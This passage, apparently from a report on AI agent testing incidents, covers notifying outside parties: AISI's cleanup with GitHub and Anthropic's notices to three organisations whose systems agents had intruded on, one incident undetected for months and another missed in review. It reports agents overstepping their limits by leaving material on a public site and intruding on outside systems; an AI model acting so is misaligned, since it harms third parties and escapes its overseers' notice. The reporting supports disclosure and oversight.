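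If a test reaches an outside organisation, that organisation needs to know too. AISI contacted GitHub before publishing its report. They worked together to remove what the agents had left on the site and notify the users involved. Anthropic notified the three organisations three days after identifying its incidents, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. But the office of US Representative Casar criticised the company because the earliest incident had gone undetected for roughly three months. A fourth incident, from January 2026, came to light only in August because Anthropic's first review had missed the transcripts that contained it.
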